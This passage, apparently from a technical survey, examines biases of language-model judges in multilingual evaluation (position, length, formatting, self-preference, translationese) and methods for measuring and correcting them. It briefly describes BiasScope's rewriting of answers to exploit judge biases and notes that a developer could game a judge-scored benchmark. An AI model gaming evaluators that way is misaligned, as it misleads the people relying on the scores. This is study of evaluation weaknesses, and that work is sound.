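For X in Spanish, the interaction is 60 − 70 − 63 + 66 = −7. X is seven points harsher in Spanish than expected from its other scores, and subtracting −7 raises its 60 to 67. Before the correction, Y is more generous than X in Spanish but less generous in the other two languages. After the correction, X is eight points more generous than Y in all three.

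Removing the interactions between judge and language guarantees that the judges rank in the same order in every language, whether or not the correction makes sense, because each corrected average equals the judge's mean plus the language's mean minus the grand mean. A fairer check is to estimate the interactions on some tasks and apply them to others. In that check, the average tau between the eight languages' rankings of judges rose from 0.65 to 0.90. This shows that the judges' habits in each language carry over from one task to the next, but not that the corrected scores are more accurate.

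The estimates are also rough. Mahmood and colleagues put the uncertainty at about 10 points with 55 tasks, and they recommend using at least three judges and 30 tasks. GPT-4o's 21-point harshness in Spanish is well beyond that uncertainty, but GPT-5.4's 8-point generosity in Swahili is within it. If a judge scores Spanish prompts differently because its comprehension of them is better or worse than the other judges', double-centering removes that difference along with the bias.

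### A gain that is hard to explain

Mahmood and colleagues compared judges' scores with human preferences using M-RewardBench, a translated collection of answer pairs for which the human preference is known. Five judges scored both answers in each pair, in seven languages. The researchers averaged the five judges' margins between the two answers and checked whether the average favoured the answer that people preferred. On a sample of 700 pairs, it did so 68.7% of the time with raw scores and 76.6% after double-centering.

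They call this their strongest evidence that the method is useful, but the gain is puzzling. In the invented example, the two interactions in each column cancel out, so the judges' average in Spanish is 63 both before and after the correction. The same holds for five judges and for margins. The correction should therefore not change a plain average over the judges or any verdict based on it.

Mahmood and colleagues don't explain where the gain comes from. It may come from broken ties. They count a tie as disagreement with the human preference, and rounding errors in the correction could break exact ties. If 16% of the pairs had been tied, breaking them at random would add eight points, about the size of the reported gain. This is a guess, and a different way of combining the judges could also be responsible. Until the cause is known, the 7.9-point rise is weak evidence that double-centering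 makes verdicts more accurate.

### A shift that all judges share

Double-centering also can't detect a bias that all the judges share. If X and Y both scored Swahili five points too low, the language's mean would fall by five points, the interactions would stay the same, and the corrected scores would still be five points too low. Detecting such a shift requires evidence from outside the panel, such as human ratings.

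A judge may well apply different standards in different languages. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) had judges rate the same answers in 23 languages, using M-RewardBench and its English original. They chose answers that people had rejected, since good ones would have clustered at the top of the scale. Averaged over four judges, the answers scored 3.71 out of 5 in Hindi, 3.25 in English and 3.20 in Italian. GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen3 32B showed the same pattern, with gaps of 0.55 to 1.28 points between the most and least generously scored languages.

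The judges largely agreed on which languages to favour. Hindi, Hebrew and Arabic were near the top for almost all of them, and English, French, Italian and Spanish near the bottom. In general, the less text a language has on the web, the higher the scores. (Skilful translators may have tidied up some bad answers, but that would hardly produce such a regular pattern.)

Zhou and colleagues suspected that judges are lenient when they are unsure. Scores were indeed higher for texts that a model found more unexpected. But the language still mattered after they accounted for this, and within a single language, harder texts often got lower scores. The cause is still unknown. Not every judge shows this leniency. Jev accepted more texts in low-resource languages, but Qwen3.8 rejected more.

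Tests that only compare pairs of answers can miss differences in the standard a judge applies across languages. The study included a reward model, which is trained to give each answer a numerical score. On safety prompts, it scored the better answer higher in 93% of English pairs and 87% of Ukrainian pairs. These rates are similar, but with a single pass mark for all languages, the model passed 23% of the answers in English and 67% in Ukrainian.

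### When a shift changes the ranking of generators

If a judge adds half a point to every Hindi answer, each generator's Hindi average rises by half a point, and the generators' order in Hindi stays the same. Arena contests normally compare two answers in the same language, so the extra half point cancels out. The interactions Mahmood and colleagues measured are harmless in the same way when a single judge ranks the generators within one language. So neither kind of shift casts much doubt on the separate leaderboards that MIRAGE-Bench made for each language.

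In the WMT26 task, Sant and colleagues' model passed almost twice as often in English as in Finnish. The gap between the two pass rates depends on how strict the judges were in each language, although the model's rank within each language does not. The judges may have been stricter in Finnish, which would make the gap look larger than it is, or more lenient, which would make it look smaller.

Average scores over several languages are misleading when generators are tested in different ones. With the averages that Zhou and colleagues found, a generator tested in English and Hindi would score 3.48, while an equally good one tested in English and Italian would score 3.23. Testing every generator in the same languages, with the same number of prompts in each, avoids this. Subtracting each language's average also helps, and in Zhou and colleagues' data it closed about 61% of the gap in acceptance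 rates. The rest remained partly because judges' scores varied more in some languages than in others.

A judge's preference for one language can also distort the ranking of answers to a single prompt if one generator answers in the wrong language. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* describes a project whose judges tended to prefer English answers even when the user had asked for another language. This preference would favor generators that fall back on English when the user asks for any other language.

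A shift in the judge's standard may not affect good and bad answers equally, even when all the answers are in the right language. If a judge adds a point to Hindi answers on a scale that ends at 5, answers that deserve 4 and 5 both get a 5, and the better generator loses its lead. Accepting more wrong answers has a similar effect, because it helps weak generators most.

The size of this effect can be calculated from the exam results of Liu and colleagues, if a judge's error rates are the same for every generator. As in an arena, the judge's errors shrink the better generator's lead. The measured lead is the true lead multiplied by (2 × the judge's balanced accuracy − 1). With Jev as the judge, a true lead of 10 percentage points would be measured as 8.7 points in English and 5.0 in Yoruba, where Jev's balanced accuracy is 74.9%. Detecting the lead in Yoruba would take about three times as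 many answers as in English. With GPT-6.1 as the judge, the same lead would be measured as 9.5 points in English and 8.6 in Yoruba.

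## Which judge biases change the ranking?

A judge's bias changes the ranking only if it helps some generators more than others. A preference for the first answer shown helps every generator equally, as long as each one is shown first about half the time. A preference for long answers consistently helps wordy generators, and a preference for the judge's own model family helps only that family.

### Answer order

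To measure position bias, researchers show a judge the same two answers in both orders. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges this way on MT-Bench in *Reliability without Validity*. An unbiased judge would pick the first answer half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 were within half a percentage point of that, GPT-5.4 was off by 8 points and Qwen3 8B by 19. Asking the same question again doesn't reveal this bias, because a judge that always leans towards one position is very consistent. Qwen3 8B's reliability on repeated runs was above 0.95.

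The size of the position bias also depends on the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 was only 4 points off on MT-Bench. But when it compared pairs of summaries in both orders in *BayesJudge* (2026), it chose the second summary shown both times in 794 cases, and the first both times in only one. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the counts were 68 and 38.

Some reversals, where a judge names a different winner after the two answers swap places, are noise. If a judge picks the better answer with probability p, independently each time, it reverses with probability 2p(1 − p), which can't exceed 50%. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, tested four older open judges, from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families, and found reversals in 55% of pairs. Gemma 2 reversed in 79%, so it must have been responding to the order of the answers. A judge that ignores the content and picks the first answer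 with probability q reverses with probability q² + (1 − q)², and q = 0.88 gives Gemma's 79%.

Randomising the order, or judging every pair in both orders, stops position bias from favouring any generator, but neither recovers the information that the judge failed to use. With random order, if position alone decides half of the contests, a true win rate of 60% shrinks to 55%, and detecting the lead takes four times as many contests. Awuni and colleagues judge each pair in both orders and count it as a tie if the verdict reverses, so more than half of their pairs gave no information about which answer was better.

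Position bias probably does the most harm at the top of a leaderboard, where models are likely to be close in quality. In *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026), six small judges compared how easy texts were to read, and they showed position bias mostly on pairs that were close in readability.

### Length and formatting

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, measured length and formatting bias using pairs of answers with the same content. In one set, one version was about 2.8 times as long as the other. In another, one version used markdown (headings, bold text and lists) and the other was plain prose. A fair judge would call every pair a tie. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the longer or formatted version minus the share for the other, so it runs from −1 to 1. The table also includes the position bias that Norman and colleagues found, measured as the distance from an even split.

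| Judge | Position | Longer version | Markdown version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.002 | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.008 | −0.12 | +0.68 |
| GPT-4o | 0.045 | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.057 | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 | +0.24 | +0.72 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost no position bias but the strongest preference for markdown, so a judge that passes the swap test can still distort a ranking badly. Each of Soumik's sets had only about 50 pairs, but most of the markdown scores are far too large to be due to chance.

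Norman and colleagues concluded that length bias has nearly disappeared. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges, and 0.001 for Llama 3.3 70B. That is hard to reconcile with Soumik's +0.44 for the same model. It is also surprisingly low for a judge that agrees with people, since voters on Chatbot Arena clearly favoured longer answers. The controlled pairs seem better evidence because they keep the content fixed, while ordinary answers of different lengths also differ in quality.

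People like formatting too, so a judge's preference for it is a bias only if it is stronger than theirs. Soumik had two people compare 30 of the markdown pairs. They chose the markdown version 57% of the time on average, while GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time and the other four judges chose it between 73% and 97% of the time. This small sample suggests that most of these judges favor formatting much more than readers do.

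The usual remedy for length bias is a regression. Yann Dubois and colleagues designed one in 2024 for AlpacaEval, where every generator faces the same baseline. In simplified form,

log odds that the generator wins = a + g × z

where z is the difference in length between the generator's answer and the baseline's, g is the judge's taste for length, and a is what remains when the lengths are equal. The corrected win rate is the one the formula predicts for z = 0. AlpacaEval's full version also allows for the difficulty of each prompt and limits the influence of very large differences in length.

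Suppose generators A and B are each compared with the baseline, and z is +1 when the generator's answer is longer than the baseline's and −1 when it is shorter.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Contests in which its answer is longer | 80% | 20% |
| Win rate when longer | 70% | 75% |
| Win rate when shorter | 50% | 55% |
| Raw win rate | 66% | 59% |
| Corrected win rate | 60% | 66% |

A's log odds of winning are 0.85 when its answer is longer and 0 when it is shorter. The midpoint, 0.42, corresponds to a win rate of 60%. B does better than A at either length but comes second in the raw ranking because its answers are usually shorter. Correcting for length puts B first.

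Arena-Hard's style control uses the same idea, with additional terms for headings, lists and bold text. It estimates the weights of these features together with the generators' strengths, as LMSYS did for human votes.

Both corrections treat extra length as worthless, but it often isn't. When Soumik cut answers short, all five judges preferred the complete version in at least 88% of cases. A generator that writes longer answers because it leaves less out will lose some deserved credit. The regression also removes only the effects of the features it includes. Stripping the markdown before judging would deal with formatting more directly, but it would spoil answers that need a table or a code block.

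Soumik also tried changing the prompt. In the best method, the judge was asked to score five criteria, reason step by step, and compare each pair in both orders. If the verdicts differed, the result was a tie. Agreement with human votes on MT-Bench rose by 11.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o gained little. Some of the gain may come from the extra ties, since the human votes include ties. But Salinas and colleagues found that asking for explanations hurt, so this method needs testing on each judge.

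### Self-preference or a better model?

In an influential early study of self-preference, Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng (2024) had models compare news summaries, including their own. They found that the better a model recognised its own summaries, the more strongly it tended to favour them. But a judge may pick its own answer because that answer is better, so if the strongest generator is also the judge, even fair verdicts will favour it.

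One solution is to compare the judge with an outside standard. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) takes the score a judge gives its own answer and subtracts a "gold" score, which stands in for the answer's real quality. Another is to keep the answers fixed and change the judge. Awuni and colleagues did this with 194 English prompts and 9,312 verdicts. No judge saw its own answers, so they measured preference for the judge's own family. The table shows the average score of each family's answers, counting a win as 100 and a tie or a reversal as 50.

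| Answers from | Judge from the same family | Average of the other three judges | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2 | 50.9 | 3.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0 | 54.4 | 7.6 |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3 | 45.9 | 8.4 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7 | 42.1 | 7.6 |

With the answers held fixed, the Qwen and Yi judges are equally biased toward their own families. Comparing each judge's scores for its own family with its scores for the others gives a bias of 16 points for Qwen and none for Yi, because Qwen's answers were the best of the four and Yi's were the worst.

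The average lift of 6.7 points would turn an even match into a win rate of about 57%, equivalent to a lead of 47 Elo points. That is three times the gap between first and tenth place on Arena in September 2026. Controlling for human judgements of quality did not reduce the effect. Familiarity may be part of the cause, since text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to it, token by token. Controlling for predictability cut the estimated family effect by 61%, though this doesn't prove that predictability caused the effect.

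Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that most earlier measurements of self-preference were too high, even those that used an answer key. If a judge fails a maths problem that its opponent solves, it probably can't tell which answer is right, so it picks its own about half the time even without self-preference. To allow for this, they replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge picks its own answer in 50% of cases and the substitute in 45%, only the 5-point difference counts as self-preference.

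Across 37,448 comparisons, only about 10% of the measured self-preference remained after subtracting the judges' preference for substitute answers from other models. None remained in the summary experiments of Panickssery and colleagues, where GPT-4 favoured its own inferior summaries of CNN articles 49% of the time but favoured other models' inferior summaries even more often. That result rests on 59 summaries, and GPT-5 decided which were inferior. The substitutes may also have been slightly better than the answers they replaced, which would hide some self-preference. Larger judges still showed a clear bias in some tests. On a multiple-choice exam, the rate at which judges favoured their own answers exceeded the rate for substitutes by 19 points for Qwen2.5 72B and 23 for Llama 3.3 70B.

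These results are consistent with those of Awuni and colleagues. The original rates were often around 40%, and a tenth of that is about four points, close to the lifts in the table. Self-preference seems to be real but much smaller than the early figures suggested.

Self-preference also affects judges that write poor answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, a Qwen model's answers came first in less than 1% of judgements, yet Qwen still ranked them higher than the other judges did. Every judge in the study favoured its own answers, and favoured answers from other models in its family about as much. The judges did this without seeing the generators' names, so the anonymity usual in arenas doesn't prevent the bias. The study also suggests that more detailed scoring criteria don't reduce it much.

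Excluding judges related to any competitor would help, but it would leave few strong judges in an arena that ranks all the leading models. An unrelated judge can also be biased. In Han and Kim's test, an OpenAI judge favoured Anthropic's generators.

### When a panel helps

Another remedy is to have judges from several companies vote. This works well against errors that differ from judge to judge. Suppose a panel has one judge from each of four model families, and each judge scores its own family 6.7 points too high. Each of the four families then gains about 1.7 points, so the gains cancel among them, but a generator from a fifth family gains nothing and falls slightly behind.

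The make-up of the judging panel affects the outcome of contests. Awuni and colleagues compared a balanced panel with one in which a judge belonged to the same model family as one of the two candidates, and the outcome differed in 18.5% of contests.

A panel does much less against errors that its members share. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine judges from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The majority of 100 human labels served as the correct answer. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of r, they carry as much information as

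k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

independent judges. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, that is 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise it above 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced less than one such case.

Kohli's panel was right on 72.0% of items and the best single judge on 71.8%. On two similar data sets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. But identifying the best judge requires human labels, and the average panel member was right only about 67.5% of the time. A panel is therefore a reasonable choice when the judges can't be tested, as long as nobody treats nine matching verdicts as nine separate pieces of evidence.

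A more varied panel of judges may not remove these biases. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten open judges provided as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, and that using different model families, prompts or training seeds did not remove the shared errors. If every judge on a panel favors markdown, combining their judgments will not remove that bias.

Multilingual studies rarely combine the verdicts of several judges. Only one of the 33 studies in *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* did, and 26 used an OpenAI model as a judge.

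### MIRAGE-Bench and the GPT family

OpenAI's GPT-4o gave the verdicts in MIRAGE-Bench, and GPT-4o and GPT-4 were also among the generators. The surrogate judge learned from GPT-4o's verdicts and scored answers partly by their similarity to GPT-4's. Thakur and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o may favour models from its own family, and say they couldn't afford to test other judges, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

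Self-preference probably doesn't explain GPT-4o's first place in English, where its strength implies that it would beat Llama-3 70B 77% of the time. Subtracting the 3 to 8 percentage points of self-preference that Awuni and colleagues found would still leave it winning about 70% of the time. GPT-4o's own bias could be larger, but native speakers in PARIKSHA also put GPT-4o at or near the top in most languages. Second place is less secure. In Spanish, GPT-4 and Llama-3 70B have strengths of 1.230 and 1.225, so even a slight preference for models from the judge's own family could have decided their order.

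The dependence matters most for the generators that Thakur and colleagues trained themselves. They had larger models answer questions from MIRACL's training set, in 16 languages, and trained smaller models on the answers. They trained one version of Mistral 7B on answers from GPT-4o and another on answers from Mixtral 8x22B. For the versions of Llama-3 8B, the answers came from either GPT-4o or Llama-3 70B. The surrogate ranked the Mistral model trained on GPT-4o's answers second, ahead of Llama-3 70B.

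Some of that success probably reflects better answers, since the training answers showed the small model how to cite passages and reply in the right language. But the surrogate gives higher scores to answers that resemble GPT-4's, whether or not they are better, so we can't conclude from the rank that the small model answers better than Llama-3 70B, or even that GPT-4o would prefer its answers.

Verdicts from GPT-4o would settle only the last point, because the model being judged was trained on GPT-4o's answers, an overlap known as *preference leakage*. A judge from an unrelated family could compare the model with Llama-3 70B on 100 questions in each of the 18 languages. Those 1,800 verdicts would cost roughly $50 to $100 at the prices Thakur and colleagues paid. Comparing the two Mistral versions would also show how much the choice of teacher mattered. Native speakers would then need to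 check a sample.

### Biases that appear outside English

Some judges prefer text that sounds translated. *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck* tested this in 30 languages, with 200 items in each. GPT-4o compared a human-written text with a version that a machine had translated into another language and back. The measure of bias is the share of verdicts favoring the machine version, counting only those that stayed the same when the order of the texts was swapped. The bias was small in languages with plenty of training data and much larger in low-resource ones.

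The judge tended to choose the machine version when its internal representation was closer to that of English text and when its wording was easier to predict from an English translation. These are correlations, so the cause remains uncertain. The test items are the same in every language, so most of the human versions are presumably translations too and may not be perfectly natural either.

This bias affects some generators more than others. One that writes Swahili with English sentence patterns would gain an advantage over one that writes as Swahili speakers do, and randomising the order wouldn't help. The same researchers trained a judge to separate the two suspect signals from the information it uses for its verdict. Compared with ordinary training, this reduced the bias by an average of 80%, 56% and 75% on three data sets. It also weakened the judge's preference for longer texts, though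 the correlation between length and rating was still 0.31.

Answers in the wrong language are easier to deal with. Thakur and colleagues found that small generators such as Gemma 1.1 2B often answered in English when the question was in another language, and some judges prefer such answers. A language-identification program can filter out most of these answers before judging with little compute, although it may be less accurate on closely related languages or text that mixes two.

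No such filter exists for bad grammar or cultural mistakes. The judge in PARIKSHA overlooked grammatical errors and agreed less with people on cultural questions. In the WMT25 task, most of the large judges did worst on naturalness. A judge that misses these faults will tend to understate the lead of models that write the language well. Measuring the size of this effect requires people who know the language.

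### Searching for unknown biases

These tests all start with a bias that somebody already suspected, but *BiasScope* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for new ones. It starts with seven known biases and pairs of answers in which one is better. A "teacher" model, Qwen2.5 72B, rewrites the worse answer to appeal to one of the biases, for example by making it longer, while trying to keep its conclusion the same. If the judge prefers the rewritten answer, *BiasScope* prompts it to explain its choice and then defend that explanation in more depth. The teacher reads these explanations, names any new biases it finds and merges duplicates.

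To test a new bias, the teacher rewrites the worse answers in JudgeBench, a set of answer pairs with known correct choices. If the judge then makes more errors than before, the bias is added to the list, and the process repeats up to four times. Examples include a preference for new or unusual information and a preference for answers that match the source word for word. The second could matter in a benchmark like MIRAGE-Bench, where generators answer from passages.

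Lai and colleagues found between 14 and 48 biases in each of seven small open judges. Rewriting answers to trigger these biases raised the judges' error rates by 6.9 percentage points on average, and by 11.1 points in maths. These figures are probably too high. They accepted a bias if errors increased at all, so a harmless rewrite would pass about half the time by chance. They also used the same test set to select the biases and measure their effect. The method is still useful for finding possible biases to test on new data. A developer who knows what a judge rewards can game a judge-scored benchmark by training a generator to produce it.

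## Can a judge's preferences train reward models and smaller judges?

Developers also use a judge's verdicts to train *reward models*, which give each answer a numerical score, and smaller judges, which cost less to run. Both score individual answers, whereas the random-forest surrogate in MIRAGE-Bench could only rank whole generators. Both also learn the judge's mistakes, which people may not notice in a language with few human raters.

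### From a verdict to a training example

Each training example consists of a prompt, the answer the judge chose and the answer it rejected. In *M-RewardBench*, Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) distinguish reward models that learn to output a score from methods that skip this step. The best known of these, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the generator itself to make chosen answers more likely than rejected ones.

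A scoring model learns by reducing this loss:

loss = −log(sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, with a strength r for each answer instead of each generator. Suppose a judge prefers answer A to answer B on a Swahili prompt, and a half-trained reward model scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.7. The difference is 0.5, its sigmoid is 0.62 and the loss is −log(0.62) = 0.47. Training raises A's score and lowers B's, and when the difference reaches 2, the loss is 0.13. If the judge had preferred B, the loss would start at 0.97 and training would lower A's score and raise B's.

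Over many similar pairs, the loss is smallest when the difference in reward equals the log odds of the judge's choice. If the judge picks the better answer 80% of the time, the difference is ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. If random mistakes lower that rate to 60%, the difference shrinks to 0.41, but the better answer still scores higher. The reward model also learns the judge's biases. If the judge picks the version with bold text 80% of the time when the content is the same, the model learns to score that version 1.39 higher.

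The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt. Adding five points to the score of every Ukrainian answer would not change the loss, so this training does not ensure that scores are comparable across languages. That may be why the reward model Zhou and colleagues tested passed far more answers in Ukrainian than in English with the same pass mark.

### Hercule and its English reference answers

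A judge that writes its reasons learns from text instead of a single number. Each training example ends in a short explanation and a score, and training makes every word of that text more likely. Such a judge can follow criteria written for the task, and people can read its explanations, but it is slower than a reward model. Specially trained judges are still uncommon. Only seven of the 33 multilingual studies in *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* used one.

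Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Lingual Auto Evaluation for Assessing Multilingual LLMs*, trained a series of judges called Hercule for Bengali, French, German, Hindi, Telugu and Urdu. They started from an English collection of answers with scores and explanations from GPT-4. GPT-4o translated the prompts and answers, 100,000 per language, while the scoring criteria, the explanations and a reference answer for each prompt stayed in English. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B on this data, separately for each language. A judge that can compare a Telugu answer with an English reference is useful because reference answers are scarce in Telugu but plentiful in English.

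For the main test, GPT-4o answered 500 human-written prompts, writing each answer to earn a particular score from 1 to 5, and people checked the answers. Agreement with the intended scores, measured by a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses, averaged 0.73 for Hercule and 0.64 for GPT-4o as judge. Without reference answers, Hercule's kappa fell to 0.66. The test favors Hercule, which was trained on 100,000 similar answers.

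For a fairer test, native speakers rated answers from three other generators in four of the languages. The table shows how each judge's scores correlated with the speakers' ratings.

| Judge | Bengali | Hindi | Telugu | Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hercule | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.72 |

With about 100 answers per language, each correlation is uncertain by roughly 0.1 either way. The results are decent evidence that a small trained judge can match GPT-4o, but weaker evidence that it does better.

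The training has to include a language other than English, though not necessarily the one the judge will work in. When Doddapaneni and colleagues trained Llama on the English originals alone, its kappa was 0.71 in French but 0.08 in Hindi. Training on any one of the six languages gave an average kappa of 0.68 to 0.71 across all six. On maths and logic questions, the judge still often ignored the reference answer and solved the problem itself, usually correctly in German and French but often wrongly in low-resource languages.

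### M-Prometheus and native data

For *M-Prometheus*, Pombal, Yoon and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write training data directly in French, Portuguese, Greek, Chinese and Hindi. For each prompt, Claude wrote five answers that deliberately varied in quality from 1 to 5, and explained each score. The team then paired better answers with worse ones. Nobody voted on these pairs, so the labels reflect only the quality Claude was aiming for. A deliberately bad Greek answer may have different flaws from those in a weak generator's Greek.

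They added this to an English collection and trained three sizes of Qwen2.5. On MM-Eval's mostly native material, the 14-billion-parameter version picked the right answer 77% of the time, compared with 72% for GPT-4o and 68% for the original Qwen model. On the translated pairs of M-RewardBench, it scored 80%, below both the original Qwen model (81%) and GPT-4o (86%).

Pombal and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model separately on native data and on translations in three languages. Training on native data gave better results on MM-Eval, on English pairs, on ranking literary translations and on choosing good answers from a batch. Translations gave better results only on M-RewardBench, by 78.2% to 76.9%. The gap is small, and M-RewardBench is itself translated, which may well favour a judge trained on translations.

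### What M-RewardBench leaves out

M-RewardBench builds on RewardBench, an English set of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer that people had checked. Gureja and colleagues used Google Translate to translate these into 23 languages and dropped prompts with bad translations or ideas peculiar to English, which left 2,869 per language. Half test reasoning, and the rest cover chat and safety. The team also added 800 pairs of translations between English and German or Chinese, which human translators had scored. A judge's score is the share of pairs in which it prefers the better answer.

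Native speakers of Hindi, Indonesian and Spanish who checked a sample agreed with the English labels on 80% to 87% of pairs at first, and on 94% to 98% after the team refined the data. Some of that increase came from talking to the annotators, who had sometimes preferred a helpful but harmful answer when the correct answer in the benchmark was a refusal.

In 2024, language models acting as judges scored about 3% lower on average in other languages than in English, and the other types of reward model scored more than 8% lower. Scores fell by one to three points when the translations came from a weaker translator than Google's. *CroCo* (2026), a study of multilingual preference training, found that Skywork-Reward-V2, an 8-billion-parameter reward model, now beats all the models in the 2024 test.

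The benchmark measures whether a judge keeps its English preferences when the text is in another language. Gureja and colleagues say they did not test cultural preferences, so the benchmark can't show whether Hindi or Korean speakers would have preferred something else. Prompts that don't suit other languages were removed, but this doesn't add the questions that Hindi speakers ask and English speakers don't. The 23 languages also include none from sub-Saharan Africa, where judges most need testing.

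### Labels that someone has checked

Training a student only on verdicts known to be right can keep it from learning its teacher's mistakes. Anugraha, Hung and colleagues (2025) did this for 72 languages in *mR3*. They collected human preferences, including votes from Chatbot Arena, and labelled exam, maths, coding and safety questions. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, judged each example under three combinations of English and the example's own language, and the team kept the example only if all three verdicts matched the label. The student therefore learned only from reasoning that reached the correct verdict, but its training left out the examples the teacher got wrong, which are presumably among the hardest.

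The 14-billion-parameter student averaged 85.0% on four preference tests, slightly above its teacher's 84.1%. But Qwen3 14B, the model it started from, already scored 83.9%. The improvement was clearer in the student's written reasoning. Native speakers rated the factual accuracy of its reasoning in their own languages at 2.78 out of 3, compared with 2.06 for Qwen3.

Neither Anugraha and colleagues nor Pombal and colleagues compared human labels with model labels at equal cost. The closest comparison is between two judges built on Qwen2.5 14B. M-Prometheus trained on about 480,000 model-labelled examples and scored 79.5% on M-RewardBench, while a version of mR3 trained on 100,000 examples with checked labels and scored 85.4%. This favours checked labels, but mR3 also trained on more languages and on maths and code. The two studies also used different prompts, and the same Qwen model, before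 any training as a judge, scored 68% on MM-Eval in one and 78% in the other.

A dollar bought about eight human votes in PARIKSHA and would buy at least 240 verdicts from the model judges that Lushtaku and colleagues tested in 2026. Model labels could therefore be much noisier than human labels and still train a better reward model or smaller judge for the same money, as long as the noise is random.

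### Learning from disagreement between languages

A judge can also check and reconsider its own verdicts without any labels, whereas double-centering adjusts the scores afterwards. In *When Languages Disagree* (Fu and Lu, 2026), the judge translates each item into four other languages and gives a verdict and reasons in each. The method then calculates the share of language pairs with the same verdict. If the share is below 0.8, the judge sees all its earlier verdicts and reasons and tries again, for up to three rounds. If one of the four verdicts differs, the share falls to 0.5, so any disagreement triggers another round.

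Fu and Lu tested it on questions with one right and one wrong answer. The judge saw one of the two, chosen at random, and had to say whether it was correct.

| Judge and test | Accuracy | Kappa across languages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, cause and effect | 58.6% → 63.4% | 0.40 → 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, ambiguous pronouns | 67.0% → 72.9% | 0.22 → 0.39 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, story endings | 74.5% → 78.8% | 0.24 → 0.32 |
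| GPT-4.1, story endings | 94.6% → 96.9% | 0.29 → 0.36 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet, cause and effect | 85.5% → 88.6% | 0.18 → 0.27 |

Qwen's accuracy rose by an average of 3.7 points across six tests. Reconsidering in only one language raised it by 1.4 points, so more than half of the gain seems to come from the other languages.

The kappas are hard to reconcile with the accuracies. If GPT-4.1 is right 94.6% of the time, its verdicts in two languages must match at least 89% of the time. On a balanced test, that means a kappa of at least 0.78. Perhaps the published figures measure whether the judge is right in the same languages rather than whether its verdicts match. They can still be used to compare before and after.

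More rounds made Qwen more consistent, but its accuracy peaked at the third round. The method also can't correct a mistake that the judge makes in every language, because a unanimous verdict ends the process. It needs many model calls for each verdict and doesn't change the judge itself. Fu and Lu suggest training a cheaper judge on the revised verdicts, but they haven't tried it.

### Do better judges produce better generators?

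A judge's accuracy on a set of pairs helps a developer only if it leads to better answers. Pombal and colleagues tested whether it does by having Qwen2.5 3B write 30 answers to each m-ArenaHard prompt in French, Chinese and Hindi. Each judge scored the 30 answers one at a time and picked the best, and Llama 3.3 70B assessed the results. The last column shows how often the chosen answers would beat the generator's ordinary ones; 50% means no improvement.

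| Judge | M-RewardBench | Literary translation (tau with people) | Win rate of chosen answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 81% | 0.31 | 55% |
| M-Prometheus 14B | 80% | 0.48 | 64% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 78% | 0.18 | 56% |
| M-Prometheus 7B | 78% | 0.44 | 66% |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 67% | 0.13 | 63% |
| Hercule | 65% | 0.35 | 65% |

Hercule has the lowest accuracy on M-RewardBench but improved the answers far more than Qwen2.5 14B, which has the highest. Across the ten open judges, the Spearman correlation between M-RewardBench accuracy and win rate is −0.08. The correlation between performance at ranking literary translations and win rate is 0.78, which is high even for so few judges. A likely reason is that both the translation test and the choice among 30 answers require a separate score for each text. A judge that gives almost every answer a 4 leaves that choice to chance, however well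 it compares two answers side by side. No people took part in the final comparison, so the win rates measure only Llama's preferences.

Anugraha and colleagues trained a generator, Qwen3 30B, by DPO on preferences from two reward models, mR3 and Nemotron-Multilingual, the second of which learned from human preferences in HelpSteer3. Both reward models score 89% on M-RewardBench, and mR3 leads by 86% to 76% on MM-Eval, but which one produced the better generator depended on the task. Nemotron produced the better chat model, raising the win rate against GPT-4.1 mini in 23 languages from 39.1% to 47.0%, compared with 45.2% for mR3. The generator trained with mR3 did better at maths and on a test of regional knowledge in 44 languages, where it scored 68.8% to the other's 66.1%.

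How the preference pairs are built matters, as well as how they are labelled. *CroCo* trains a model on pairs of its own answers, with the two answers in different languages. Writing the prompt in the language of the rejected answer instead of the chosen one made results worse in six of seven languages, with the largest drop, 4.7 points, in French.

### Errors that pass from teacher to student

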